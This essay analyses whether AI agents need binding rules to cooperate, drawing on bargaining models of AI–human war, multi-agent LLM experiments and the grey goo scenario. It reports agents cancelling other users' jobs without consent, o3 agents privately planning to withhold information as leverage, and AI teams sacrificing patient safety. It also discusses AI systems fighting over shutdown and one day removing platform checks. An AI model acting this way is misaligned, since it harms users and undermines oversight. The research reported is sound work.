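Cooperation depends on how much the parties change between interactions. If two AI agents are replaced every two months but deal with each other a thousand times a day, they have about 60,000 dealings before either is replaced, so cooperation on routine matters could easily last. Cooperation is harder to sustain on rare, important decisions, such as whether to run a dangerous experiment, because the parties may have changed completely before the next one comes up. It would help if each successor inherited its predecessor's promises and reputation, because the relationship could then continue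 after the agents are replaced.

Human institutions do not speed up along with the systems. Suppose the two systems cannot detect cheating themselves and rely on a human auditor, who reports it only after *k* deals. The cheat collects *T* in all *k* of them, and the condition becomes

(δ*s*)ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With δ*s* = 0.81, cooperation can survive a delay of three deals, since 0.81³ is about 0.53, but not a delay of four, since 0.81⁴ is about 0.43. An auditor who takes three weeks is therefore just quick enough for weekly deals. If dealings and change both become ten times faster, three weeks cover 30 deals, and 0.81³⁰ is about 0.002. The systems could then no longer depend on the auditor to sustain cooperation, though they could still cooperate if they caught each other cheating immediately.

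### Promises under shifting power

Retaliation also requires the victim to be strong enough to retaliate later. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines this problem with a model of war associated with the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources and fighting would destroy part of it. If each has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Both are better off with any split that gives each more than 0.4. Rational parties may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. The second obstacle, called the commitment problem, can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts.

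It arises most clearly when one side is gaining strength. Goldstein's version has two periods, and a side that wins a war in the first also takes whatever there is to divide in the second. Suppose there is one unit to divide in each period, and fighting reduces what each side gets by 0.1 per period. The declining side has a 0.7 chance of winning now, but only 0.3 in the next period.

If the declining side fights now, it expects to get 0.7 of each unit, minus 0.2 lost to fighting, for a total of 1.2. If it keeps the peace, the rising side can give it at most the whole first unit. In the second period the rising side could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will leave the declining side no more than 0.4. Peace is therefore worth up to 1.4 to the declining side, which is more than the 1.2 it expects from fighting, so a bargain is possible.

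If the declining side's chance of winning instead falls from 0.9 to 0.1, fighting at once is worth 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 to it. In the second period the rising side could get 0.8 by fighting, so it will concede at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining side, so it attacks. The war is wasteful because the rising side expects to gain nothing from it (0.2 less 0.2 in costs) and would promise more than 0.2 of the second unit to avoid it. But both sides know in advance that the rising side would do better to break that promise once the second period arrives.

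A gradual shift in power is less dangerous than a sudden one. In a three-period version of the example, if the declining side's chance of winning drops straight from 0.9 to 0.1 after the first period, fighting at the start is worth 2.4 to it and peace at most 1.4. If the chance drops to 0.5 and then to 0.1, peace is worth up to 2.2. Fighting is still better, but by 0.2 instead of 1. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties may be able to keep avoiding war through bargaining when power shifts continuously.

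Goldstein thinks AI could produce unusually large and sudden shifts. More data and computing power have made AI systems steadily more capable, some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and systems that improve themselves could speed up progress. He also cites Jack Levy, a scholar of war, who argues that a fast shift makes leaders expect their rival to end up far ahead and gives them less time to find allies or reach a settlement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies similar reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

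One of Goldstein's remedies is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. In the two-period example, a limit that kept the declining side's later chance at 0.6 instead of 0.1 would make peace worth up to 1.7, more than the 1.6 from fighting. Getting the rising side to accept the limit and keep to it is difficult. Goldstein points out that a dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves, or whether humans may switch them off, is a dispute over future power, and any compromise changes the balance. His analysis is meant for AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. A far stronger system would lose little by fighting and might not need to bargain.

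Fast change also leaves less time for precedents to form. Goldstein draws on Thomas Schelling's argument that enemies limit their wars by relying on lines that both can recognise, such as a coast, a border or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Restraint is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint too. Past behaviour can supply that confidence, but humans and AIs have never fought each other, and AIs may have no cities or civilians that we could agree to spare in return for their sparing ours. Two AI systems built in similar ways might find lines they both recognise more easily.

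*Freeing Thucydides* grants that faster change makes commitment problems worse but argues that higher stakes increase the pressure to negotiate. In the two-period model, higher stakes have this effect only if war becomes more costly relative to the prize. With chances of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.25 per side per period cuts the value of fighting to 1.3 and lifts the most that peace can offer to 1.35. If the prize grows as fast as the cost, nothing changes. A war that might destroy both sides is costly in this sense, so the shared risk at the centre of mishka's argument could help to keep the peace. A commenter on the post is more pessimistic and thinks rising stakes could make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war. The post also expresses the hope that AIs might enforce bargains after inspecting one another's workings, which would tackle the commitment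 problem directly.

### Rules that provide for their own amendment

A rule that suits today's systems may be useless or harmful next year, so parties that expect to change need a way to revise their rules without starting again. Financial regulators made such revisions manually. The SEC adopted its 2010 trading halts as a trial that would end that December unless renewed. After the March 2020 halts, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange widened its overnight price limit on E-Minis from 5% to 7% to match the trigger for halting share trading, but the change did not take effect until October.

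AI systems might amend their own rules faster. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) reports a small-scale test of this at the AI laboratory of the bank Grupo Santander. Six AI modules, three running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three running GPT-4, evaluated six proposed methods for getting a network of computers to agree even when some of them are faulty or sending false information. Each module applied its own criterion, such as sound proofs, simplicity or efficiency. All six methods had already met four fixed requirements, including that the method work whenever fewer than a third of the computers are faulty.

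The study applied four decision rules to the same proposals:

| Decision rule | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Any module can veto | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| Rule designed by the modules | 2 |
| The same rule after one amendment | 3 |

When every module had a veto, at least one rejected each proposal. Averaging the modules' scores let every proposal through, because high scores from some modules made up for low scores from others. The modules then designed a new rule. It rejected a proposal if another did at least as well on every score and better on at least one. It also rejected any proposal that some module judged too far below the best available. The remaining proposals went through a limited number of voting rounds, during which the support required could fall. No proposal could pass while a specific technical objection to it was unresolved.

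The modules next proposed changes to this rule's numerical settings, such as how large a shortfall to allow. An amendment needed four of the six votes, and this one got five. It also had to preserve the four requirements, a record of every decision that outsiders could check, and a fixed limit on the number of rounds. The old version remained available in case the new one caused trouble. Under the amended rule, the modules accepted one more proposal.

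The study shows that AI models can carry out an orderly amendment, but little more. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran the experiment once and made one amendment, and they say they have not shown that repeated amendments would lead anywhere good. They counted how many proposals passed, which doesn't show whether the third was worth accepting. They also say that each run took considerable outside work to check the logs and the fixed requirements. If people have to do that checking, their speed will limit how quickly rules can be amended.

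The modules also had nothing to gain at one another's expense, and none grew stronger during the experiment. Between real rivals, an amendment clause could recreate the commitment problem within the agreement. If voting power depends on strength, or a system can multiply its votes by copying itself, the rising side can later vote to take back what it conceded. Terms that no vote can change offer some protection, provided that a side loses enough by breaking them. In the example where the declining side's chance falls from 0.9 to 0.1, it would need a guaranteed 0.6 of the second unit to do as well from peace as from war. That would leave the rising side with 0.4, when it could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would have to lose at least 0.4 from breaking the guarantee, on top of its losses from the fighting itself.

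## What tests of current AI agents show

Researchers can test part of the claim by putting several AI agents in a shared setting, adding or removing a rule, and counting what goes wrong. The losses are small, such as a missed appointment or an empty lake in a simulation, but the earlier definition of need applies to them too.

### A separate agent for every user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The study ran up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba through 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, in four settings where users compete for something limited.

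In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers have computing jobs to run overnight on a shared budget too small to cover them all. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. A team whose agents could message one another reached 30%, and a team that could not communicate reached 7%. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32%, 12% and 2% respectively.

Part of the trouble was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Another problem was that GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a rule against it would protect individual users but might lower the total score.

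Two other settings show what a rule can add. In the first, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which must move a routine appointment to fit each one in. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if another caller supplied it, and to book before ending the call. In the second, four programmers want their corrections accepted before a software release, but the shared test machines cannot check them all in time. The agents learned the release manager's order of priority, and a lead agent dropped the lowest-priority correction at the start. The table gives each team's shortfall from a perfect score, in percentage points.

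| Setting | Model | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 34.7 | 8.2 | 26.5 |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 29.5 | 4.7 | 24.8 |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 22 | 3 | 19 |
| Software release | Opus 5 | 19 | 3 | 16 |

The stronger model lost less without the rule and gained slightly less from it. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance, particularly in the software setting, where only five runs per scenario used the rule. Still, these results give no evidence that the stronger model needed the rule more. With the rule, the teams also went from scoring below their coordinators to scoring above them, though the coordinators worked without the added instructions.

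The last setting is a group food order or booking in which one user makes a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that others pay less. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent ordered before the message came into its view. Written house rules against checking out early and overriding other agents helped the Claude teams a little. A check built into the platform, which blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, helped much more. Like the five-second trading pause of 2010, it worked because nobody could skip it. When failed Opus 5 runs were repeated unchanged, 45.5% succeeded, compared with 73.1% when the check was added. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 30.3% and 62.3%.

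### Teams with a single goal

The users in those settings wanted different things, but agents can also fail together when they all work for the same client. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found on 12 tasks that teams of models behaved less ethically than the same models working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using five Claude models and about 30 runs per condition on their two programming tasks.

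In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The task was done both by a lone agent, which wrote the whole program, and by a team, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not message one another.

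Teams gave up more safety than lone agents running the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and by 35 or 36 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With the two weakest models it fell by 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the order was nearly reversed: Mythos Preview lost only 3 points and the others 12 to 17. (A gap can also widen because the lone agent has improved, so a large one doesn't necessarily mean that the team got worse.)

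Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap between lone agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the models, lone agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the analysis adjusted for these three behaviours. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the model used to search the transcripts for these behaviours was given each run's outcome, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

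The remedies differed mainly in whether they gave one agent the job of checking. Appointing a safety lead with authority to change anyone's code raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, while the specification alone added 15. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Neither did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety, apparently because a rule that binds everyone equally can leave each agent waiting for the others to act.

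The sepsis results conflict with Hammond and colleagues' expectation that systems with identical goals will coordinate better as they improve, though this was a harsh test because the programmers could not talk to each other. A group chat closed part of the gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which suggests that stronger models may make better use of a way to communicate.

### Weaker and stronger models in the same game

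In 2024 it looked as if greater capability might be enough for AI agents to share a resource without exhausting it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the stock left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Each model played 15 runs of up to 12 months. GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4 in one. Most of the weaker models exhausted it in the first month.

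Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and planning but can also make them less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested them in a public goods game, in which each player can pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally among all players, whether or not they paid. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 20. GPT-4o's rate fell to 33% when it had to work through 15 steps before deciding. The effect was much weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated 99 times out of 100 without extended reasoning and 93 times with it.

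Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but the more o1 agents a group contained, the less it earned in total. This is the conflict between private gain and shared loss described earlier.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added a way to enforce a norm. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. If all seven are in the same group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. Where punishment is allowed, an agent can spend one token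 to take three from another. If the other six each spent one token to punish a free-rider, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by not contributing.

Agents running Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, joined the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Agents running the reasoning model o1-mini joined it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. At its medium setting, o3-mini, also a reasoning model, always joined, contributed about 11 tokens and never free-rode. Most models had five runs, and two had only one. Because the agents chose their own groups, the figures don't show how much the sanctions affected contributions, since agents already willing to cooperate may have preferred that group. Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people in the original human experiment mostly punished.

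In later models, the trend differs by developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 kinds of game, in 51,906 trials. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's Flash models. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated about 70% of the time. The developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Something in how companies train their models therefore seems to affect cooperation more than the models' capability does.

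Low cooperation alone does not show that a rule would help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* measured the effect of a written rule when agents lost nothing by sharing information. Ten copies of a model, each holding information the others needed, were told to maximise the group's revenue over 20 rounds. Under the rule, they were to ask for what they needed, send whatever others asked for, and hand in each task as soon as it was ready. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of what perfect play achieves, averaged over five runs. The last column applies the reported percentage gains to the results without the rule.

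| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 |

The rule helped two models in the middle of the range most. GPT-4.1-mini handled the tasks too badly to benefit much, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already doing most of what the rule required. o3-mini did not fit this pattern, since it started at 50 and gained only 13 points. o3 could do the tasks, completing 95% of those possible when the system answered its requests automatically, but it was often unwilling to share information with others. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled its output to 49%, well above its result with the written rule.

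The models' general ability, measured by user ratings, had almost no correlation with their results (0.16). But with only eight models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### A disaster that everyone shares

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,950 games with five models, using the game closest to mishka's scenario. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*, which varied from 0 to 1 across the games.

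An equal split costs each player 20 and leaves 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps (1 − *p*) × 40 on average, which is 36 when the risk, *p*, is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.9. The group should therefore pay only if *p* is above 0.5. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four paid even when there was no risk. Several correctly said which choice was worth more at a given risk, but their payments hardly changed with the risk. The models seem to have followed a habit of paying a fair share rather than responding to the risk. Removing the hints and moral wording from the instructions made little difference.

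A habit of this kind can protect a group as long as every member has it. In mixed groups where the others paid exactly their share, one agent that stopped paying in the last round often made the whole group miss the target. Groups that had paid more than they needed to could still reach it. Because the models hardly responded to danger, their success at high risk is poor evidence that more capable systems would restrain themselves when the stakes were high.

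### When conditions or members change

Rules also have to keep working when new members join. In the original GovSim, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three simulated months, then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit and had not seen the earlier discussions. Five of 15 runs lasted to the end, compared with eight of 15 without the newcomer, and the agents' shares became more unequal. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, so a norm can pass to a new member that did not initially want to follow it.

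Talking helped more generally, cutting overuse by 21%. Adding a sentence that made agents think about what would happen if everyone behaved as they did also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that this sentence warned that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. It contained no threat and set no limit, but it made the resource last significantly longer.

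In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write binding laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Eight models played 40 runs with laws and 40 without in each of three versions of the fishing game. When the lake stayed productive, nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them, although a difference of that size could be chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could only just feed five agents over the whole game, the rate was 5% with or without laws. When it shrank until it could feed only four, the rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

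The agents could see a way out of the last situation and often drafted laws to remove a member, but they seldom passed them. Rehm put one such law to repeated votes. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the member it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. Starting with a shared reserve of 100 units worked better than relying on such laws. It raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly with all five members still present, so groups with a reserve had less need for a removal law.

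Change can also leave every agent with outdated information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents a choice of two servers for their jobs. One server had failed and then recovered, but the shared status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down. In one version, with 12 groups of GPT-6 Luna agents per condition, 60.9% of jobs missed their deadline. Reminding the agents of the existing rules lowered this to 51.6%. Telling them that the server might recover, without saying when, lowered it to 6.8%.

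Once the agents knew about the recovery, too many could choose the same server. In one test, nine jobs remained, and one server could finish six while the other could finish two. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, shown proof that the first server worked, all chose it, so only six of the possible eight jobs got done. Each agent had responded sensibly to the same fact, but they had no convention for splitting up, such as drivers have for which side of the road to use. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, spread out the requests and got more jobs done.

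None of these experiments compares slow and fast changes of the same size, so they don't test the effect of speed alone. Affonso's comparison of model generations is relevant to part of the question. A user who replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that cooperated 6.3% of the time instead of 50.3%. (Affonso describes this as defecting 33 times more often, but defection less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%.) A partner relying on the old agent's record would expect far more cooperation than it got.

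### Norms that nobody designed

In a 2025 review, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because interactions between agents create risks of their own. Researchers from City St George's, University of London, and two other universities argue in a 2026 study that groups of agents can develop new norms and pathologies as they grow.

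The experiments contain small examples of both. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, o3 agents began to treat information as a bargaining chip even though there was no market. They explicitly discussed withholding or leverage in 39% of their private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in none of theirs. Ezaki and colleagues saw a different pattern in a version of the server test with no failure. When agents could see the previous round's traffic, the same thing happened in all 12 groups. All 16 agents chose the larger server, the ten it turned away switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting switched back. The jobs finished sooner when agents could not see the previous round's traffic.

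Regular behaviour can arise without any agreement, but it may be bad. It may also fall short of a full norm. The server agents behaved alike because they ran the same model on the same information. None of them expected the others to behave that way or objected when they didn't. A population of different models might lose such a pattern immediately.

### From these agents to far more capable ones

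Averages over a few dozen runs reveal little about rare disasters. If a group without rules had a 5% chance of catastrophe in each run, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none in 30 runs. The experiments also start again after every failure. An agent that overfishes a simulated lake gets a new one in the next run, whereas mishka's argument is about mistakes that nobody survives. A rule's effect on the average score may therefore not show whether it would prevent such a mistake.

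These results give no firm basis for predicting how more capable models will behave either. Stronger models did better in the 2024 fishery simulation, but reasoning models did worse in the 2025 public goods games, and in the 2026 tests, whether more capable models did better depended on the developer and the task. This is evidence against the idea that cooperation follows automatically from intelligence, at least up to the level of the models tested, but it does not show that the need for rules keeps rising beyond that level.

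Most of the losses in these tests fell on users, patients or characters in a game, and tests of agents with no lasting stake in the outcome cannot show much about what AI systems themselves need. The agents also could not change the payoffs or remove the platform check that made them read their messages. A far more capable system might do both, and a rule that works now because no agent can get round it would then depend on the system's willingness to follow it.

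## The grey goo example

The machines in the grey goo scenario would multiply faster than bacteria and could destroy nearly all life but, unlike current AI agents, they could not read a rule or decide whether to follow it. They are a useful test of the claim because they combine great leverage and speed with almost no intelligence.

### Drexler's warning

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his example of one such machine in a bottle of chemicals. The number of machines doubles every thousand seconds, so after ten hours (36 doublings) there are more than 68 billion. Drexler warned that tough machines able to feed on almost anything in the open could "reduce the biosphere to dust in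 a matter of days".

Drexler later played the danger down. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories do not need machines that roam and copy themselves, and that weapons are a more serious worry. In *No gooey nonsense* (2008), Drexler calls the goo scenarios "popular fantasies" that grew out of ideas already obsolete by 1992.

Nobody has built a machine of this kind, and some researchers doubt that anyone could. One difficulty is that electrostatic and other attractions are proportionately much stronger at very small scales, so the machine's moving parts would tend to clump together and jam unless water filled it.

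### How fast goo could spread

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumes that the machines would work and asks what would slow them down. The smallest plausible one would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them, its descendants could convert all life on Earth into more machines in about two hours. Drifting on the wind from a single release, they would need almost a month to spread worldwide, but an attacker could cut that to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 places.

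Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules of heat. If warming of the Earth's surface is limited to about 19°C, the goo can multiply freely only until it weighs 0.001% as much as all living things. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months. With a limit of 4°C, the goo would need about 20 months. Goo that ran much hotter would boil or burn its own food. Freitas concludes that there would be time to detect the goo and respond.

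In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply on the Extropians mailing list (an early internet forum on future technology), Finney (2000) objects that the 20-month figure makes sense only if goo could eat most of the biosphere while people noticed nothing but the temperature. Finney also points out that plants already need only about 38 MJ per kilogram. At 10 MJ, the seven months shrink to three weeks. This is a fair criticism, since the reassuring figures assume that goo needs more energy per kilogram than plants do.

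Kurzweil (2006), an inventor and writer on technology, describes a stealthier attack. The machines first use one in a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) of the biosphere's carbon atoms, which on Freitas's estimate is about a kilogram of carbon worldwide. They spread out, wait for a signal and then multiply where they are. Using all the carbon would take about 50 doublings, because 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. Kurzweil says this second stage would last about 90 minutes, which works out to about 108 seconds per doubling.

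Heat probably rules that out. Even if replication released only 0.1 MJ of heat per kilogram, which Freitas says no known design could achieve, the final doubling would have to last about 1,000 seconds to avoid boiling the water in the goo's food. But the heat limit protects living things less than it seems to, because overheating would kill the biosphere even if the goo never finished eating it. Kurzweil's first stage would also be far too small to detect by its heat.

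### Accident or design

Freitas thinks grey goo is highly unlikely to arise by accident. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, goes further and says that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of accidental goo. To become grey goo, a single tiny machine would need five abilities: moving about, protecting itself from chemicals and sunlight, storing and reading its own blueprint, breaking down whatever it finds, and building copies of itself from the results. The fabricators in a molecular factory would have only the last of these, and would stop working if removed from the factory.

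The argument supports "very unlikely" better than "absolutely no risk". Someone might, for instance, build a machine to clean up oil spills and give it most of the five abilities for good reasons. Still, the greater danger is that somebody makes goo on purpose. The Center mentions blackmail and irresponsible hobbyists, whom it compares to people who release computer viruses.

### From goo to shared rules

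The grey goo example is an argument that self-copying machines need binding rules. Releasing one such machine can change the whole planet, and it multiplies so fast that others may have only days to respond. Without limits, the copies ruin their surroundings, and perhaps themselves when their food runs out or burns.

*Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* does not mention grey goo, but a careless release of it would closely resemble the careless experiments that mishka fears. Grey goo would also threaten AI systems more directly than a bioweapon would. Freitas expects it to feed mainly on living things, because rock contains little carbon or usable energy, but his paper also lists tyres, asphalt and the insulation on electrical wiring as possible food. A data centre could not run for long without insulated wires.

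The last step is the weak one. A limit on what the copies do does not have to be an agreement among them. Whether they would gain anything from an agreement depends on how accurately they copy themselves.

### If every copy is exact

Exact copies all run the same program, so they all follow any limit the designer puts in it. In the seven-month case, for example, the heat problem means that machines that could copy themselves in 100 seconds have to wait longer after each doubling, until the last doubling takes almost four months. If the program contains this waiting rule, every copy follows it. Promises, penalties and reputations are unnecessary, and an agreement would only add overhead, so by the earlier definition the copies' need for one is zero or less.

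Avoiding overheating and infighting is good for the copies but bad for the living things around them, because it lets the goo finish consuming those living things. If a designer left out the waiting rule, the copies would overheat together. They would be better off if they all slowed down, but they would have no way to agree to do it.

### If copies vary

Suppose that a copying error deletes the waiting rule from one machine just as the others begin to slow down, so that it goes on doubling every 100 seconds. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ machines by then, or roughly 2⁹⁵, so with enough food in reach the mutant's descendants would outnumber all the rest in under three hours. Natural selection would favour them even though they might then burn the food supply and end the goo altogether.

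Cancer is similar. Hoenigsberg, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, argues that animals had to evolve controls on cell lines that multiply faster by not performing their functions in the body. These controls are part of the body and did not arise from any agreement among the cells.

How likely is such a mutant? The chemist Manfred Eigen, who studied the origin of life, showed in the 1970s that there is a limit to how long a message can be and still survive repeated copying. Let *L* be the number of symbols in the message and *u* the chance of an error in each symbol. A copy is correct with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ, which is close to e⁻ᵘᴸ when *u* is small. Suppose that a correct copy leaves σ times as many offspring as a faulty one. The correct version then persists if σe⁻ᵘᴸ is greater than 1, which means

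*L* < ln σ / *u*

This is the error threshold. For a message of a million symbols and σ = 2, *u* must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Above that rate, errors build up faster than selection removes them, and the message is lost.

Staying below the threshold keeps the correct version going but does not prevent mutants. The expected number of mutants is roughly copies × *L* × *u*. Suppose there are 10³⁰ copies, each with a message of a million symbols. At Freitas's smallest size, these copies would together weigh about 0.03% as much as all living things. If *u* is 10⁻³⁰, there will be about a million mutants. If *u* is 10⁻⁴⁰, the expected number is 0.0001, or about one chance in 10,000 of any mutant at all. Most mutants would not work. But if one error in a million produced a machine that ignored its limits, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one such machine when *u* is 10⁻³⁰.

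Error rates this low are plausible for digital instructions. Freitas and Merkle describe using a checksum, a short code calculated from the instructions, to halt construction if the instructions no longer match it. A 128-bit checksum misses a random error about once in 3 × 10³⁸ cases.

The machinery can also have faults. Freitas and Merkle expect error rates of 10⁻⁸ per manufacturing operation for an early assembler and 10⁻¹⁵ for a mature one. If building a machine of 20 million atoms takes one operation per atom, even the lower rate would leave a fault in one machine in 50 million. Nearly all such faults would be fatal or harmless, but the book quotes a warning from Phoenix that a badly built robot arm might tend to build arms with the same defect. The defect would then pass from parent to copy without any change in the instructions, so no checksum would catch it.

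Capability matters here too. In the newsgroup discussion *Is this stuff for real?*, Phoenix (1991) cautioned against assuming that nanomachines will mutate just because cells do, since they would copy themselves quite differently. Taylor (1991) replied to similar arguments in the same discussion that much depends on the design. A rigid machine that follows exact rules will usually break if something changes. But people will probably want machines that can cope with unexpected situations, and Taylor expected designers to achieve this with trainable networks that spread their knowledge over many connections. If an error altered such a network, the machine would probably still work and "just do something a little different". On this view, more adaptable replicators are more likely to drift, which plausibly links capability to the need for control. Taylor presents this as a likely tendency, not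 a logical necessity.

### The argument over error correction

Members of the Extropians list argued about evolving goo in September 1999. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had said that if military goo got that far, everyone would be dead. Clark (1999), in *Goo is grey not black*, answered that the Earth might get a second chance. Clark argued that radiation would sometimes scramble the machines' programs, and that a machine that could climb above the others and take their sunlight, or eat them, would have an advantage, so the goo would begin to evolve. Clark also expected the machines to start passing on what they had learned, which would make them evolve as fast as human culture does.

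Bradbury (1999) replied the same day, arguing that radiation could scramble the programs only if the machines turned off their error-correcting codes, extra data used to repair damaged messages. Starving machines might do this, as starving bacteria tend to. Bradbury added that goo might evolve even faster if its machines pooled their computing power.

Neither gives numbers, and the answer depends on them. With 10³⁰ copies, codes that reduce *u* to 10⁻³⁰ would leave plenty of variation for the evolution Clark describes, whereas codes that reduce it to 10⁻⁴⁰ would almost certainly prevent that evolution. Bradbury's point about starvation is more interesting, because copying would become inexact when food runs short, which is when selection is strongest. But machines would respond this way only if a designer had built in the response or an earlier error had produced it. In a later exchange about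 engineered bacteria, Bradbury (2001) suggested removing the emergency response that raises the bacteria's mutation rate, and welcomed the idea of making dangerous genes "brittle", so that any mutation in them disables the cell.

Some makers might prefer goo that evolves. Leitl (1999), writing about self-copying weapons, expected evolution to produce whatever the designers had left out. Such a weapon would also endanger its owners, since nothing would stop its descendants from attacking them.

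### Safeguards in machines and agreements among makers

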